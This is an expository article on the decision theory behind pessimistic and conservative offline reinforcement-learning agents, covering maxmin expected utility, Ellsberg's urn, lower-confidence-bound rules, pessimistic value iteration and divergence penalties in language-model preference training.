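# Decision-theoretic foundations for pessimistic and conservative AI agents

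## Choosing when the data fit more than one model

In standard decision theory, an agent that does not know what its choices will lead to should assign a probability to each way the world might be and pick the option with the highest expected value. But when an artificial agent learns from limited data, several models of its environment may fit the data equally well and recommend different actions, and the agent may have no good grounds for saying how likely each model is. Many learning algorithms respond pessimistically by picking the option whose lowest expected value under any of these models is highest.

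Economists and statisticians faced the same problem decades earlier. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility, which applies the worst-case rule to choice in general. Leonard Savage's minimax regret compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight. Robust Bayesian analysis checks how much a conclusion changes when the starting probabilities change. Whether pessimism is a defensible attitude for an AI agent, or just a useful engineering habit, depends a good deal on how sound these older theories are.

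### Acts, states and expected utility

Most of the vocabulary comes from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state of the world is a full description of whatever the agent is unsure about, and exactly one state is true. An act is something the agent can choose, and it determines an outcome in every state. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A prior P gives each state a probability before the relevant evidence comes in. The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s)).

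Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, while going without has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. With a 30% chance of rain, going without has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so an agent that maximizes expected utility leaves the umbrella at home. With a 60% chance, going without has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent takes the umbrella.

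An agent's utility function also reflects its attitude to risk. If a second $50 adds less to someone's life than the first did, that person may well take a sure $45 over a fair coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. This is risk aversion, and it involves no doubt about the probabilities, since the coin is known to be fair.

For coins and roulette wheels, the probabilities come from the physical set-up. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that most uncertainty outside gambling halls is of another kind. Savage's solution was to infer the probabilities from the agent's own choices. He proved that an agent whose preferences obey a short list of axioms behaves exactly as if it assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility. The axiom challenged most in what follows is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome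 in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what that shared outcome is.

### Learning from logs and learning by trial

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A value function gives the expected return from a particular starting point.

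The word "state" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. In a Markov decision process, a state is the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position or a patient's latest test results. In Savage's sense, a state of the world is the whole truth about the environment, so its counterpart in reinforcement learning is a model, which is a complete specification of the rewards and transition probabilities. A policy π then counts as a single act, and its payoff under model m is J(π, m), which is already an average over the randomness within the model. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the Markov assumption and lets policies and models depend on the entire history of actions, observations and rewards, but the same correspondence holds.

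An online learner gathers its own data by acting, which is fine in a simulator. Jiang and Xie give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples where it is not fine. People are part of the environment in these settings, nobody can simulate them accurately, and the learner's bad early decisions affect real patients and students. An offline learner instead works from a fixed dataset, often the logs of how somebody else ran the system.

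Learning from logs makes a new policy hard to test, because the logs record only what followed the old policy's actions. An image classifier is easier to test, since anyone can estimate its error rate by running it on labelled images held back from training. Coverage therefore matters when learning from logs, meaning how well a dataset represents the situations a given policy would meet and the actions it would take. The simplest version that Jiang and Xie describe requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take in the same state.

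*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly the smallest case in which coverage fails. An agent faces two slot-machine arms, but its dataset contains pulls of only one, which pays out half the time. A collection of reward models fitted to this dataset made very similar predictions for the sampled arm, while their predictions for the other arm had roughly ten times the spread. However many more pulls of the sampled arm were added, models in which the other arm is excellent would fit the data as well as models in which it is worthless.

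An online learner could find out which model is right by trying the uncertain action a few times, and an offline learner cannot, so the two treat uncertainty in opposite ways. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard online strategy is to raise value estimates wherever the agent is uncertain, which leads it to explore. An offline learner that did this would commit to poorly supported actions and have no chance to collect the data that would correct it. Pessimistic algorithms therefore lower the uncertain estimates, although this makes them pass over some good actions.

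### Ellsberg's urn

Should the agent treat its ignorance about the second arm as another risk and assign it a probability? The usual reference is the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where people can calculate probabilities or estimate them from past cases, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Machina and Siniscalchi note that Knight nevertheless expected people to form an estimate under uncertainty and act on it like any other probability. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), argued that many reasonable people do not do this because their information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. He called this quality of information ambiguity.

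His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The agent chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV, on the color of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
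| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People commonly choose I over II and IV over III, but no prior fits both choices. Let R, B and Y be the probabilities of the three colours, and let $100 have utility 1 and $0 have utility 0. Preferring I to II requires R > B, while preferring IV to III requires B + Y > R + Y, and so B > R. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because I and II both pay nothing on yellow, III and IV both pay $100 on yellow, and the two pairs are otherwise identical.

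Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve observe in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* that, with only two prizes, the utilities can be set to 0 and 1 whatever the person's attitude to risk.

A set of priors does fit both common choices. Ellsberg's admissible distributions are all those of the form (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Such a set of distributions is called a credal set. The lowest chance of winning across this set is 1/3 for bet I and 0 for bet II, and 1/3 for bet III and 2/3 for bet IV, so an agent that maximizes its lowest chance of winning chooses bets I and IV, as most people do. The worst case has to be taken over distributions, because an agent that looked only at the worst single outcome would be indifferent between the bets, since all four can pay $0.

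People who choose the known chances in this way are ambiguity averse. Those with the reverse preferences are ambiguity seeking, and those indifferent within each pair are ambiguity neutral. An ambiguity-neutral Bayesian holds one prior and maximises expected utility under it.

Howard Raiffa offered what Machina and Siniscalchi call the standard argument that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should presumably prefer a coin flip between I and IV to a coin flip between II and III. Yet both coin flips give exactly a 50% chance of $100, whichever ball is drawn. The weak step is the presumed preference between the coin flips. Bets II and III are each ambiguous, but in opposite directions (black balls help one and hurt the other), so flipping a coin between them cancels the ambiguity. A person who dislikes ambiguity therefore has a reason to value the mixture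 more than its parts, and the argument works only against someone who doesn't value mixing for this reason. Ellsberg also reported that several sophisticated people, including Savage, examined their conflict with the axioms and kept their choices. This counts against the view that the axioms are self-evident, but persistence alone doesn't make a choice rational.

The behavioural evidence is less consistent than the example's fame suggests. The original result holds up well among business owners and actuaries as well as students, but it weakens considerably when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side. Experiments that Machina and Siniscalchi review also found that people tended to favour ambiguity when the known chance of escaping a loss was small. Binmore and colleagues varied the share of red to find the point at which each subject became indifferent. To their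 surprise, treating the two unknown colours as equally likely predicted choices substantially better than rival theories did, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. These findings don't affect the logical point that a pattern of choice can be orderly and still fit no single prior. How many people choose this way also does little to settle how an AI agent should choose.

### Pessimism, conservatism and risk aversion

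Pessimism and conservatism are worth distinguishing, though writers on offline learning often use the terms interchangeably. Ni and colleagues, for example, define "conservatism" in a footnote as shorthand for the deliberate injection of pessimism.

Pessimism is a way of ranking options. Given a set 𝓜 of models, the agent scores each policy by its lowest value in the set and solves

max over π of ( min over m in 𝓜 of J(π, m) ).

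The set may be a confidence set, which contains the models that a dataset does not rule out at a chosen error level. When the agent instead has a credal set of distributions over models, it takes the lowest expected value across those distributions.

Conservative behaviour stays close to what is recorded in the data or what a mentor or default policy has already done. In Cohen and Hutter's agent, it results from pessimism. The agent maximises its worst-case reward over the most probable world-models, which makes it wary of novel actions. Because such an agent explores too little, they also let it hand decisions to a mentor.

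Pessimism and conservatism can each occur without the other. An agent that only repeats actions it has seen a mentor take in the same state is fully conservative, but it never computes a worst case. Cohen and Hutter think this approach may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, the same state rarely recurs. A pessimistic agent, on the other hand, will abandon its current policy at once if that policy earns 10 and an untried one earns at least 15 under every surviving model.

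Risk aversion differs from pessimism because it comes from the utility function and doesn't require a set of models. A pessimist with no doubt that a coin is fair will choose a flip between utilities of 100 and 0 over a sure utility of 40, because the flip's expected utility is 50. Ellsberg similarly noticed that a rule that penalises ambiguity will tend to favour familiar strategies, "even perhaps at high risk", because their odds are usually better known.

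Ellsberg used "pessimist" in a narrower sense than the modern one, for someone who really expects the worst. His subjects only acted as though bad cases were somewhat likelier than their best estimates implied. He proposed scoring an act by ρ × (its expected utility under the best-guess distribution) + (1 − ρ) × (its lowest expected utility in the set), where ρ measures confidence in the best guess. With a utility of 6 for winning, a best guess that treats black and yellow alike, and ρ = 1/4, bets I to IV score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4. Researchers in offline learning would call this rule partly pessimistic, but in their sense the word implies nothing about what the agent expects to happen, and an agent that ranks its options by their worst cases can still make perfectly accurate forecasts.

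### Two models and three acts

In an invented example, an agent takes over a process that people have run for years, and it has their records. It can keep the current practice (Keep), switch to a new one (New), or adopt part of the change (Hedge). Two models, M1 and M2, fit the records equally well. They give the same payoff for Keep, which the records cover, but different payoffs for New and Hedge. The payoffs are utilities, so they already include any risk aversion. The agent's evidence does not determine p, the probability of M1, but it limits p to a credal set from 0.1 to 0.6.

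| Act | Payoff under M1 | Payoff under M2 | Expected value | Range over the credal set | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | p is below 0.2 |
| Hedge | 60 | 35 | 35 + 25p | 37.5 to 50 | p is between 0.2 and 0.27 |
| New | 100 | 20 | 20 + 80p | 28 to 68 | p is above 0.27 |

Each act's expected value is linear in p, so its minimum and maximum fall at the ends of the credal set. Keep and Hedge tie where 35 + 25p = 40, at p = 0.2. Hedge and New tie where 35 + 25p = 20 + 80p, at p = 3/11, or about 0.27. Hedge is not the best act under either model, so only an agent unsure which model is true could have a reason to pick it.

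The worst case depends on how far the credal set restricts the relative probability of M1 and M2, as well as on which models fit the data. An agent that knew only that both models fit the data would have to let p range from 0 to 1, which would widen the range for New to 20 to 100.

Both crossing points fall inside the credal set, so no act is best throughout. New is best over roughly two thirds of the interval, but counting that in its favour treats every p from 0.1 to 0.6 as equally likely, which amounts to using a single prior over the models, with p = 0.35. The agent is using an interval because it lacks good evidence for such a prior.

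## How offline learning algorithms compute a worst case

The example of Keep, Hedge and New gave the payoffs and the credal set. A learning algorithm has to build a set of plausible models from data and find each policy's lowest value in that set, often with far more policies than it could list. The algorithms differ mainly in whether the set contains values of single actions, value functions of whole policies, or complete models.

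### The optimizer's curse

Suppose that ten slot-machine arms each pay out with probability 1/2, and a learner has data from four pulls of each. Any one arm pays out on at least three of its four pulls with probability 5/16, so the chance that at least one of the ten has an average of 0.75 or more is about 98%. A learner that picks the arm with the highest average will therefore nearly always expect at least 0.75, but it will earn 0.5 on average. Each arm's estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest introduces bias because that estimate is more likely than the others to have been raised by luck. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

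*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes the same problem as a spurious correlation. For a policy chosen in advance, unbiased errors average to zero across possible datasets. A learned policy depends on the same data as the errors, so it tends to favor actions whose values are overestimated. Uneven coverage makes this worse. An arm with a single lucky pull can look better than a superior arm with thousands of pulls, and more data on the superior arm won't correct the overestimate.

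*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) argues that overestimation is the normal case in practice. It suggests that most real tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and only a few good ones, with too little data to estimate the value of most of them accurately. Some bad policies will then be overestimated, and one of these probably has the highest estimate. The argument rests on plausible assumptions about real tasks, but researchers have also widely observed overestimation on deep-learning benchmarks, usually together with poor performance.

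### Two arms with unequal data

The standard remedy is to subtract a margin for error. Take two arms with rewards between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true mean lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the average of n independent samples, with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69.

| Arm | Samples | Average | Margin | Interval for the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
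| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.136 | 0.464 to 0.736 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.679 | 0.071 to 1 |

(B's upper limit would be 1.429, but no mean can exceed 1.) Each interval fails to contain its true mean at most 5% of the time, so both contain their true means at least 90% of the time.

A greedy rule chooses B because B has the higher average. The lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule chooses A because A's lower bound is 0.464 and B's is 0.071. If B's average stayed at 0.75, the LCB rule would switch to B once B had 23 samples.

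The LCB rule does more here than correct for luck in B's small sample. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, so B gave a 1 on three of its four pulls. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on each arm's probability of giving a 1 would estimate that probability at 0.667 for B and 0.598 for A. B's estimate already includes a correction for its small sample, and the Bayesian still chooses B. The LCB rule chooses A because it ranks arms by the lower ends of their confidence intervals.

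Choosing the arm with the highest LCB score is equivalent to maxmin over a set of models. Each model is a possible pair of true means (a, b), and the confidence set contains every pair with a between 0.464 and 0.736 and b between 0.071 and 1. This set is a rectangle, or a box if there are more arms. The lowest values over the set are 0.464 for arm A and 0.071 for arm B, which are their LCB scores. Randomizing doesn't help, because both arms have their lowest values at the same corner of the rectangle. A policy that plays B with probability q therefore has a lowest value of 0.464(1 − q) + 0.071q, which is highest at q = 0.

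*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) compares a box with an ellipsoid in one-step problems where the expected reward is a linear function of d known features. The box's guarantee is at least as good as the ellipsoid's, up to logarithmic factors. The ellipsoid leaves out the corners, which would make it less pessimistic at the same width, but the paper makes it about √d times as wide as the box so that it still contains the truth with high probability.

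### One well-covered policy is enough

The case for lower bounds rests on a short derivation that works for any number of steps. Let L(π) be a lower bound on the true value J(π) of every policy π, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest L. Compare it with any other policy π′. Adding and subtracting L(π′) and L(π̂) gives

J(π′) − J(π̂) = [J(π′) − L(π′)] + [L(π′) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − J(π̂)].

L(π′) − L(π̂) is at most zero because π̂ has the highest L. L(π̂) − J(π̂) is at most zero because L is a lower bound. What remains is

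J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − L(π′).

The learner's loss against any comparator is therefore at most the amount by which it underestimates that comparator. For A, this is at most 0.736 − 0.464 = 0.272. For B, it could be as much as 0.93, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. So a pessimistic learner is sure to do about as well as any policy on which it has good data, but it may miss a better policy on which it has little.

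The greedy rule lacks this protection. If an ordinary estimate Ĵ replaces L, the last bracket becomes Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), the overestimate of whichever policy the learner picked. That choice depends partly on noise, so a guarantee has to allow for the largest overestimate of any policy. Underestimates are less harmful, because the learner needs only one good policy that isn't badly underestimated. Buckman and colleagues prove that this asymmetry holds for any choice that maximizes an imperfect proxy for the real objective, not just in reinforcement learning.

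They also looked at subtracting only a fraction α of the margin. The bound on the loss then contains (1 + α) times the comparator's margin plus (1 − α) times the largest margin of any policy. Full pessimism (α = 1) removes the largest margin but doubles the comparator's. The best α is generally between 0 and 1, so the theory doesn't always support using the full worst case.

The practical gain is that the dataset can contain less. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) lists the usual assumptions about the data from strong to weak. The strongest requires the old policy to have tried every reachable combination of state and action. A weaker one limits how much more often any policy may visit a combination than that combination appears in the data. The weakest, single-policy coverage, requires only that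 the data include the states and actions of one optimal policy. Jiang and Xie point out that even this policy need not be optimal, since the learned policy can be compared with any decent policy that the data cover.

The difference can be huge, as in a problem with two actions at each of 20 steps where every sequence of actions leads to its own state. There are about a million paths, so however the data are spread, some path will be at least a million times as frequent under the policy that follows it as in the data. Covering every policy is therefore impractical, but a log of one good path is easy to collect.

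Pessimistic learning differs from copying the logged behavior. Buckman and colleagues consider a dataset with a few expert runs and many random ones. An imitation algorithm gets worse as more random runs are added, while a pessimistic algorithm that measures its uncertainty still does about as well as it would have with the expert runs alone.

### Penalties at every state and action

In a problem with many steps, the margin for a policy depends on how well the data cover the situations it leads to, which depends on dynamics that the learner doesn't know. Jin and colleagues avoid this by applying the margin one step at a time. Their pessimistic value iteration assumes episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It starts from the last step and works backwards. At step h it does the following:

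1. Use regression to predict, from the state s and action a, the reward plus the value V̂ₕ₊₁ already computed for the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γₕ(s, a), and cut the result to the possible range, 0 to H − h + 1. Call this Q̂ₕ(s, a).
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q̂ₕ, and record that number as V̂ₕ(s).

The penalty has to be at least as large as the regression error at every state, action and step, with high probability. When there are few enough states to count visits, the penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. It has the same form as the exploration bonus in online learning, with the sign reversed.

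If the penalties are valid, the loss against the optimal policy π* is at most

2 × Σₕ E[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where the expectation follows the states and actions that π* would visit. The factor of 2 is there because the regression may already be too low by Γₕ before the algorithm subtracts Γₕ again. With ten steps and a penalty of 0.05 at each step along the optimal path, the loss is at most 1, on a scale from 0 to 10. Thin data elsewhere don't matter, and the algorithm doesn't need to know in advance which path is optimal.

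Jin and colleagues work this out in full for linear Markov decision processes, where the transition probabilities and expected rewards are linear in a known vector φ(s, a) of d features. The penalty becomes

Γₕ = β √( φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ ),

where Λₕ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data at step h. This is small for combinations of features that the data contain many times. The multiplier β grows with d and H. If the data cover the optimal policy well, the loss falls as one over the square root of the number of episodes.

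For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the expected ratio of its loss to Σₕ E[√(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ)] is at least some fixed constant. Pessimistic value iteration matches this lower bound up to the multiplier β, so no algorithm can do much better by this measure. The measure divides loss by the uncertainty along the optimal path, so a given loss counts for more when the data cover that path well, which is where pessimism is strong. But by plain minimax regret, an optimistic rule can do as well as a pessimistic one.

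The algorithm also needs strong assumptions about the class of functions that its regression can fit. Subtracting a penalty may move the value estimate outside this class. To keep the next regression accurate, theorists often assume that the class can represent the expected reward plus next-state value for every possible value function. Jiang and Xie show that a linear class meets this condition only if the problem is a linear Markov decision process. The algorithm is also pessimistic about each state and action separately, much like the rectangular sets in robust Markov decision processes, even though the errors may partly cancel in a policy's total value.

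### Worst cases over whole policies

Tengyang Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 to apply pessimism once, to the value of the whole policy. The true value function f of a policy π satisfies the Bellman equation, in which f(s, a) equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of continuing with π from the next state. For each policy, the algorithm keeps every candidate function that nearly satisfies this equation on the data, a set called the version space. It scores each policy by the lowest starting value among the functions in its version space, then picks the policy with the highest score.

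The algorithm estimates how far a candidate is from satisfying the equation by taking its squared prediction error and subtracting the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves when predicting the same target. The subtraction is needed because the next state is random, so even the true value function leaves prediction errors, and the size of this noise depends on the candidate.

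In the version that Jiang and Xie give, the loss against a comparator π′ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

V_max / (1 − γ) × √( C(π′) × ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

Here V_max is the largest possible return, n is the number of recorded transitions, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies. C(π′) is the largest ratio of how often the comparator π′ visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If C(π′) is 100 times larger, the same guarantee requires 100 times as much data.

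The score is a lower bound as long as the class of candidates contains the true value function of every policy. For the bound to be tight, the data must also cover π′, and the class must be Bellman complete for π′. This means that for any function in the class, the expected reward plus the discounted value that the function gives to continuing with π′ is also in the class. Poor coverage of some other policy only makes that policy's score too low, which is harmless.

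The version space method can also work with less data coverage than pessimistic value iteration. In the linear case, the data only has to cover the average feature vector under π′, while pessimistic value iteration needs data covering every direction that π′ visits. The version space method is hard to compute, however. Xie and colleagues offer a more practical variant that alternates between finding the worst value function for the current policy and shifting the policy toward actions to which this function assigns high values. It returns a random mixture of all the policies it produces. The variant is efficient for linear functions, but for others each round may involve a hard optimization problem.

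The model-based form is the most direct because it applies the unmodified maxmin formula to models. Its confidence set contains every candidate model under which the recorded transitions are nearly as likely as under the best-fitting model. If the true model is one of the candidates, the guarantee is much like the one for version spaces and also requires single-policy coverage, but it does not depend on the number of policies.

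*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) addresses how large the set of models should be for problems with finitely many states and actions. The set includes every model whose predicted transition frequencies are within a distance ρ of the recorded ones, measured by a form of relative entropy. As the record gets longer, the chance that the worst-case estimate is still too high falls exponentially at the rate ρ. In the long run, no other estimator that achieves this rate is less conservative. Finding the worst model in such a set is NP-hard in general. The paper's method takes time exponential in the number of states and actions, although it did well on standard test problems.

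Pessimism about total return can also make a learner abandon a good existing policy. Suppose a system currently uses arm A, and a third arm C has an interval from 0.47 to 0.48. The LCB rule switches to C, even though A's value may be as high as 0.736. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that scores a policy by its lowest advantage over a reference policy, J(π, m) − J(π_ref, m). The reference scores zero under every model, so the chosen policy must score at least zero. It is therefore at least as good as the reference under every model in the set, including the true one if it is there. With A as the reference, C's lowest advantage is 0.47 − 0.736 = −0.266, so the system keeps A.

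### Where deep learning breaks the proofs

These guarantees apply to methods that engineers rarely run as written. Pessimistic value iteration needs a valid error margin at every state and action, and nobody has a dependable way to compute one for a neural network. A common substitute uses the outputs of the network's last layer as φ in the linear formula. The proof requires known features in which the environment is linear, and learned features are not guaranteed to meet this requirement. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* warns that using the linear bounds with arbitrary network features can produce misleading confidence.

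Version-space methods find the worst value function by training two networks against each other. This is hard to tune, so practical versions go back to the usual step-by-step value updates. In problems of fixed length, these updates fix the values at later steps before fitting the earlier ones. Pessimism about the policy's starting value can then do little to influence the later estimates, and the proof no longer applies.

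Many systems also train a separate network to represent the policy. Because all states share this network, training has to trade off mistakes in one state against mistakes in another. It can only weight states by how often they appear in the data, which may differ from how often a good comparator policy would visit them. Jiang and Xie list finding an efficient method for this case as an open problem.

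More seriously, the confidence set may not contain the truth. L is then not guaranteed to be a lower bound, and the last step in deriving the central inequality fails. Pessimism accounts for uncertainty about which candidate is right, but not for the possibility that all of them are wrong. A bigger network may not fix this, because adding functions to a class can make it violate Bellman completeness more.

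Partly for these reasons, many practical algorithms penalize departures from the old policy. Buckman and colleagues show that this is pessimism with a very crude measure of uncertainty, which ignores how much data there is on each action. Such an algorithm may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data.

### KL penalties in language-model training

Language-model developers use the same kind of penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to predict those preferences. The developers then train the language model to earn high predicted reward. In the terms used above, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The reward model is reliable only for responses like the ones people compared, so the optimizer's curse applies here too, and training can drift toward responses whose reward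 the model overestimates.

The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and reference models assign to a response. Jiang and Xie consider this a very weak restraint because the logarithm stays fairly small even when the ratio is huge.

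For example, suppose the reference model produces a certain kind of response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points. This adds only 0.01 to the root-mean-square error on the reference model's own responses, so ordinary testing would probably miss it. If the new model produces such responses 10% of the time, its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 1.06. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the penalty subtracts only about 0.05 points, while the error adds 1 point to the average predicted reward. A model trained to fully optimize this objective would produce these responses almost every time.

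Coverage-based penalties use the ratio π/π_ref itself. The average of this ratio over the new model's responses, minus 1, is the chi-squared divergence, which is about 10,000 in this case. With a weight of only 0.001, the penalty would limit the overrated responses to about 0.5% of the total. A KL weight of 1 would limit them to about 2%, but it would also block changes that the data support well. For moving entirely to a response that the reference model already gives one time in ten, the KL penalty would be 2.3 points and the chi-squared penalty 0.009.

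In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues applied this idea to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version penalizes a mixture of the chi-squared and KL divergences, and they proved that it needs only single-policy coverage. The main worry is that coverage of whole responses is a strict standard for long texts. If the new model makes each of 500 words 5% more likely than the reference model does, the probability ratio for the whole response is about 40 billion, even if the change is harmless.

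## The maxmin rule and the axioms behind it

Ranking policies by their lowest value across a set of models is older than machine learning. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Abraham Wald considered a statistician who has to act without knowing which of several distributions produced the data. When no prior over the distributions exists, or the statistician doesn't know it, Wald thought it generally reasonable to choose the procedure whose largest expected loss across the distributions is smallest. A loss is a negative utility, so this rule chooses the option with the highest minimum expected utility.

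Keep, Hedge and New have lowest payoffs of 40, 35 and 20 across the two models, so Wald's rule selects Keep. It would select Keep even if the probability of M2 were one in a million, because it ignores how probable the models are. Maxmin expected utility corrects this by taking the minimum expected utility over a credal set. When p, the probability of M1, ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, Keep still has the highest minimum, but better evidence for M1 could now change the choice. If the lower limit on p rose above 3/11, the rule would select New. The upper limit has no effect here, since all three acts do at least as well when M1 is more probable.

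### Six axioms about mixtures

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that became a 1989 article, Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences lead an agent to choose this way. They used Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 framework, in which an act f assigns to each state s a lottery f(s) with known probabilities. The state is like the result of a horse race, where people may disagree about the odds, and the lottery is like a roulette wheel. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives f's lottery with probability α and g's otherwise.

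As in Raiffa's argument, mixing can remove ambiguity. In Ellsberg's urn, an equal mixture of a bet on black and a bet on yellow wins half the time when the ball is black or yellow, so its chance of winning is exactly 1/3 however many of those balls are black.

In the axioms below, f ≽ g means the agent finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g means it strictly prefers f to g, and f ∼ g means it is indifferent between them. The weight α lies strictly between 0 and 1.

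| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h | The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive |
| Certainty independence | For constant h, f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h | Diluting two acts with the same constant act preserves their order |
| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α and β between 0 and 1 | No act is infinitely better or worse than another |
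| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f | Mixing two equally good acts never makes things worse |
| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The agent is not indifferent to everything |

Expected utility theory uses a stronger independence axiom, in which h can be any act. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) give a simple case against it in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the probabilities of two states. Act f yields 1 in one state and 0 in the other, while g does the reverse, so the agent is indifferent by symmetry. Now mix each act equally with f. Mixing f with itself changes nothing, but mixing g with f produces a sure 1/2. Full independence requires the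 agent to remain indifferent, although the agent now has a reason to prefer the sure 1/2. Mixing with a constant act can't produce such a hedge, so certainty independence avoids the problem.

The same reasoning shows how an agent can prefer the bet on red in Ellsberg's urn. Under full independence, an agent that is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow would value an equal mixture of the two the same as a bet on black. But the mixture has the same known 1/3 chance of winning as a bet on red, so the agent should also be indifferent between red and black. Maxmin over all possible urns avoids this conclusion because it values the mixture at 1/3 but the bets on black and yellow at 0 each.

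Uncertainty aversion requires only that the agent not dislike hedges. An ambiguity-neutral Bayesian is indifferent between a mixture and its equally good parts, and so satisfies all six axioms.

Certainty independence is also more restrictive than it looks. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2010) point out in *A more robust definition of multiple priors* that it requires an agent with linear utility to have the same attitude to ambiguity whatever its wealth and however large the stakes. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026) prove in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* that two common assumptions about choice over time also make attitudes to ambiguity independent of wealth.

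### From the axioms to a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of probability distributions such that

f ≽ g if and only if min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

The function u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, and non-degeneracy makes C unique too.

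1. Among constant acts, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function. Every act is exactly as good as some constant act, whose utility serves as the act's value.
2. Write an act as a list x of utilities, one for each state, and call its value I(x). Certainty independence implies that I(kx) = kI(x) for any positive k, and that adding c to the utility in every state adds c to the value. Uncertainty aversion implies that I(x + y) ≥ I(x) + I(y).
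3. These properties make I concave. For any x, there is therefore a linear function that equals I at x and is nowhere below it. Monotonicity keeps the function's weights from being negative. The weights add up to 1 because a sure utility of c has the value c, so they form a probability distribution.
4. Collect one such distribution for every x. Each distribution in the collection gives x an expected utility of at least I(x), and one of them gives exactly I(x), so I(x) is the minimum.

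The set C is closed and convex because adding averages or limits of its members never changes a minimum. Including them all makes C unique. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren later derived the maxmin rule for Savage's original acts, so the result doesn't depend on building lotteries into the acts.

With two models, an observer could work out C from the prices an agent puts on two bets. If the agent's probabilities for M1 range from 0.1 to 0.6, it values a bet that pays 1 under M1 at 0.1, its lowest probability for M1. It values a bet that pays 1 under M2 at 0.4, its lowest probability for M2, which means its highest probability for M1 is 0.6. The two prices add up to 0.5, whereas a Bayesian's would add up to 1, and the shortfall equals the width of the interval.

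### Sets from preferences and sets from data
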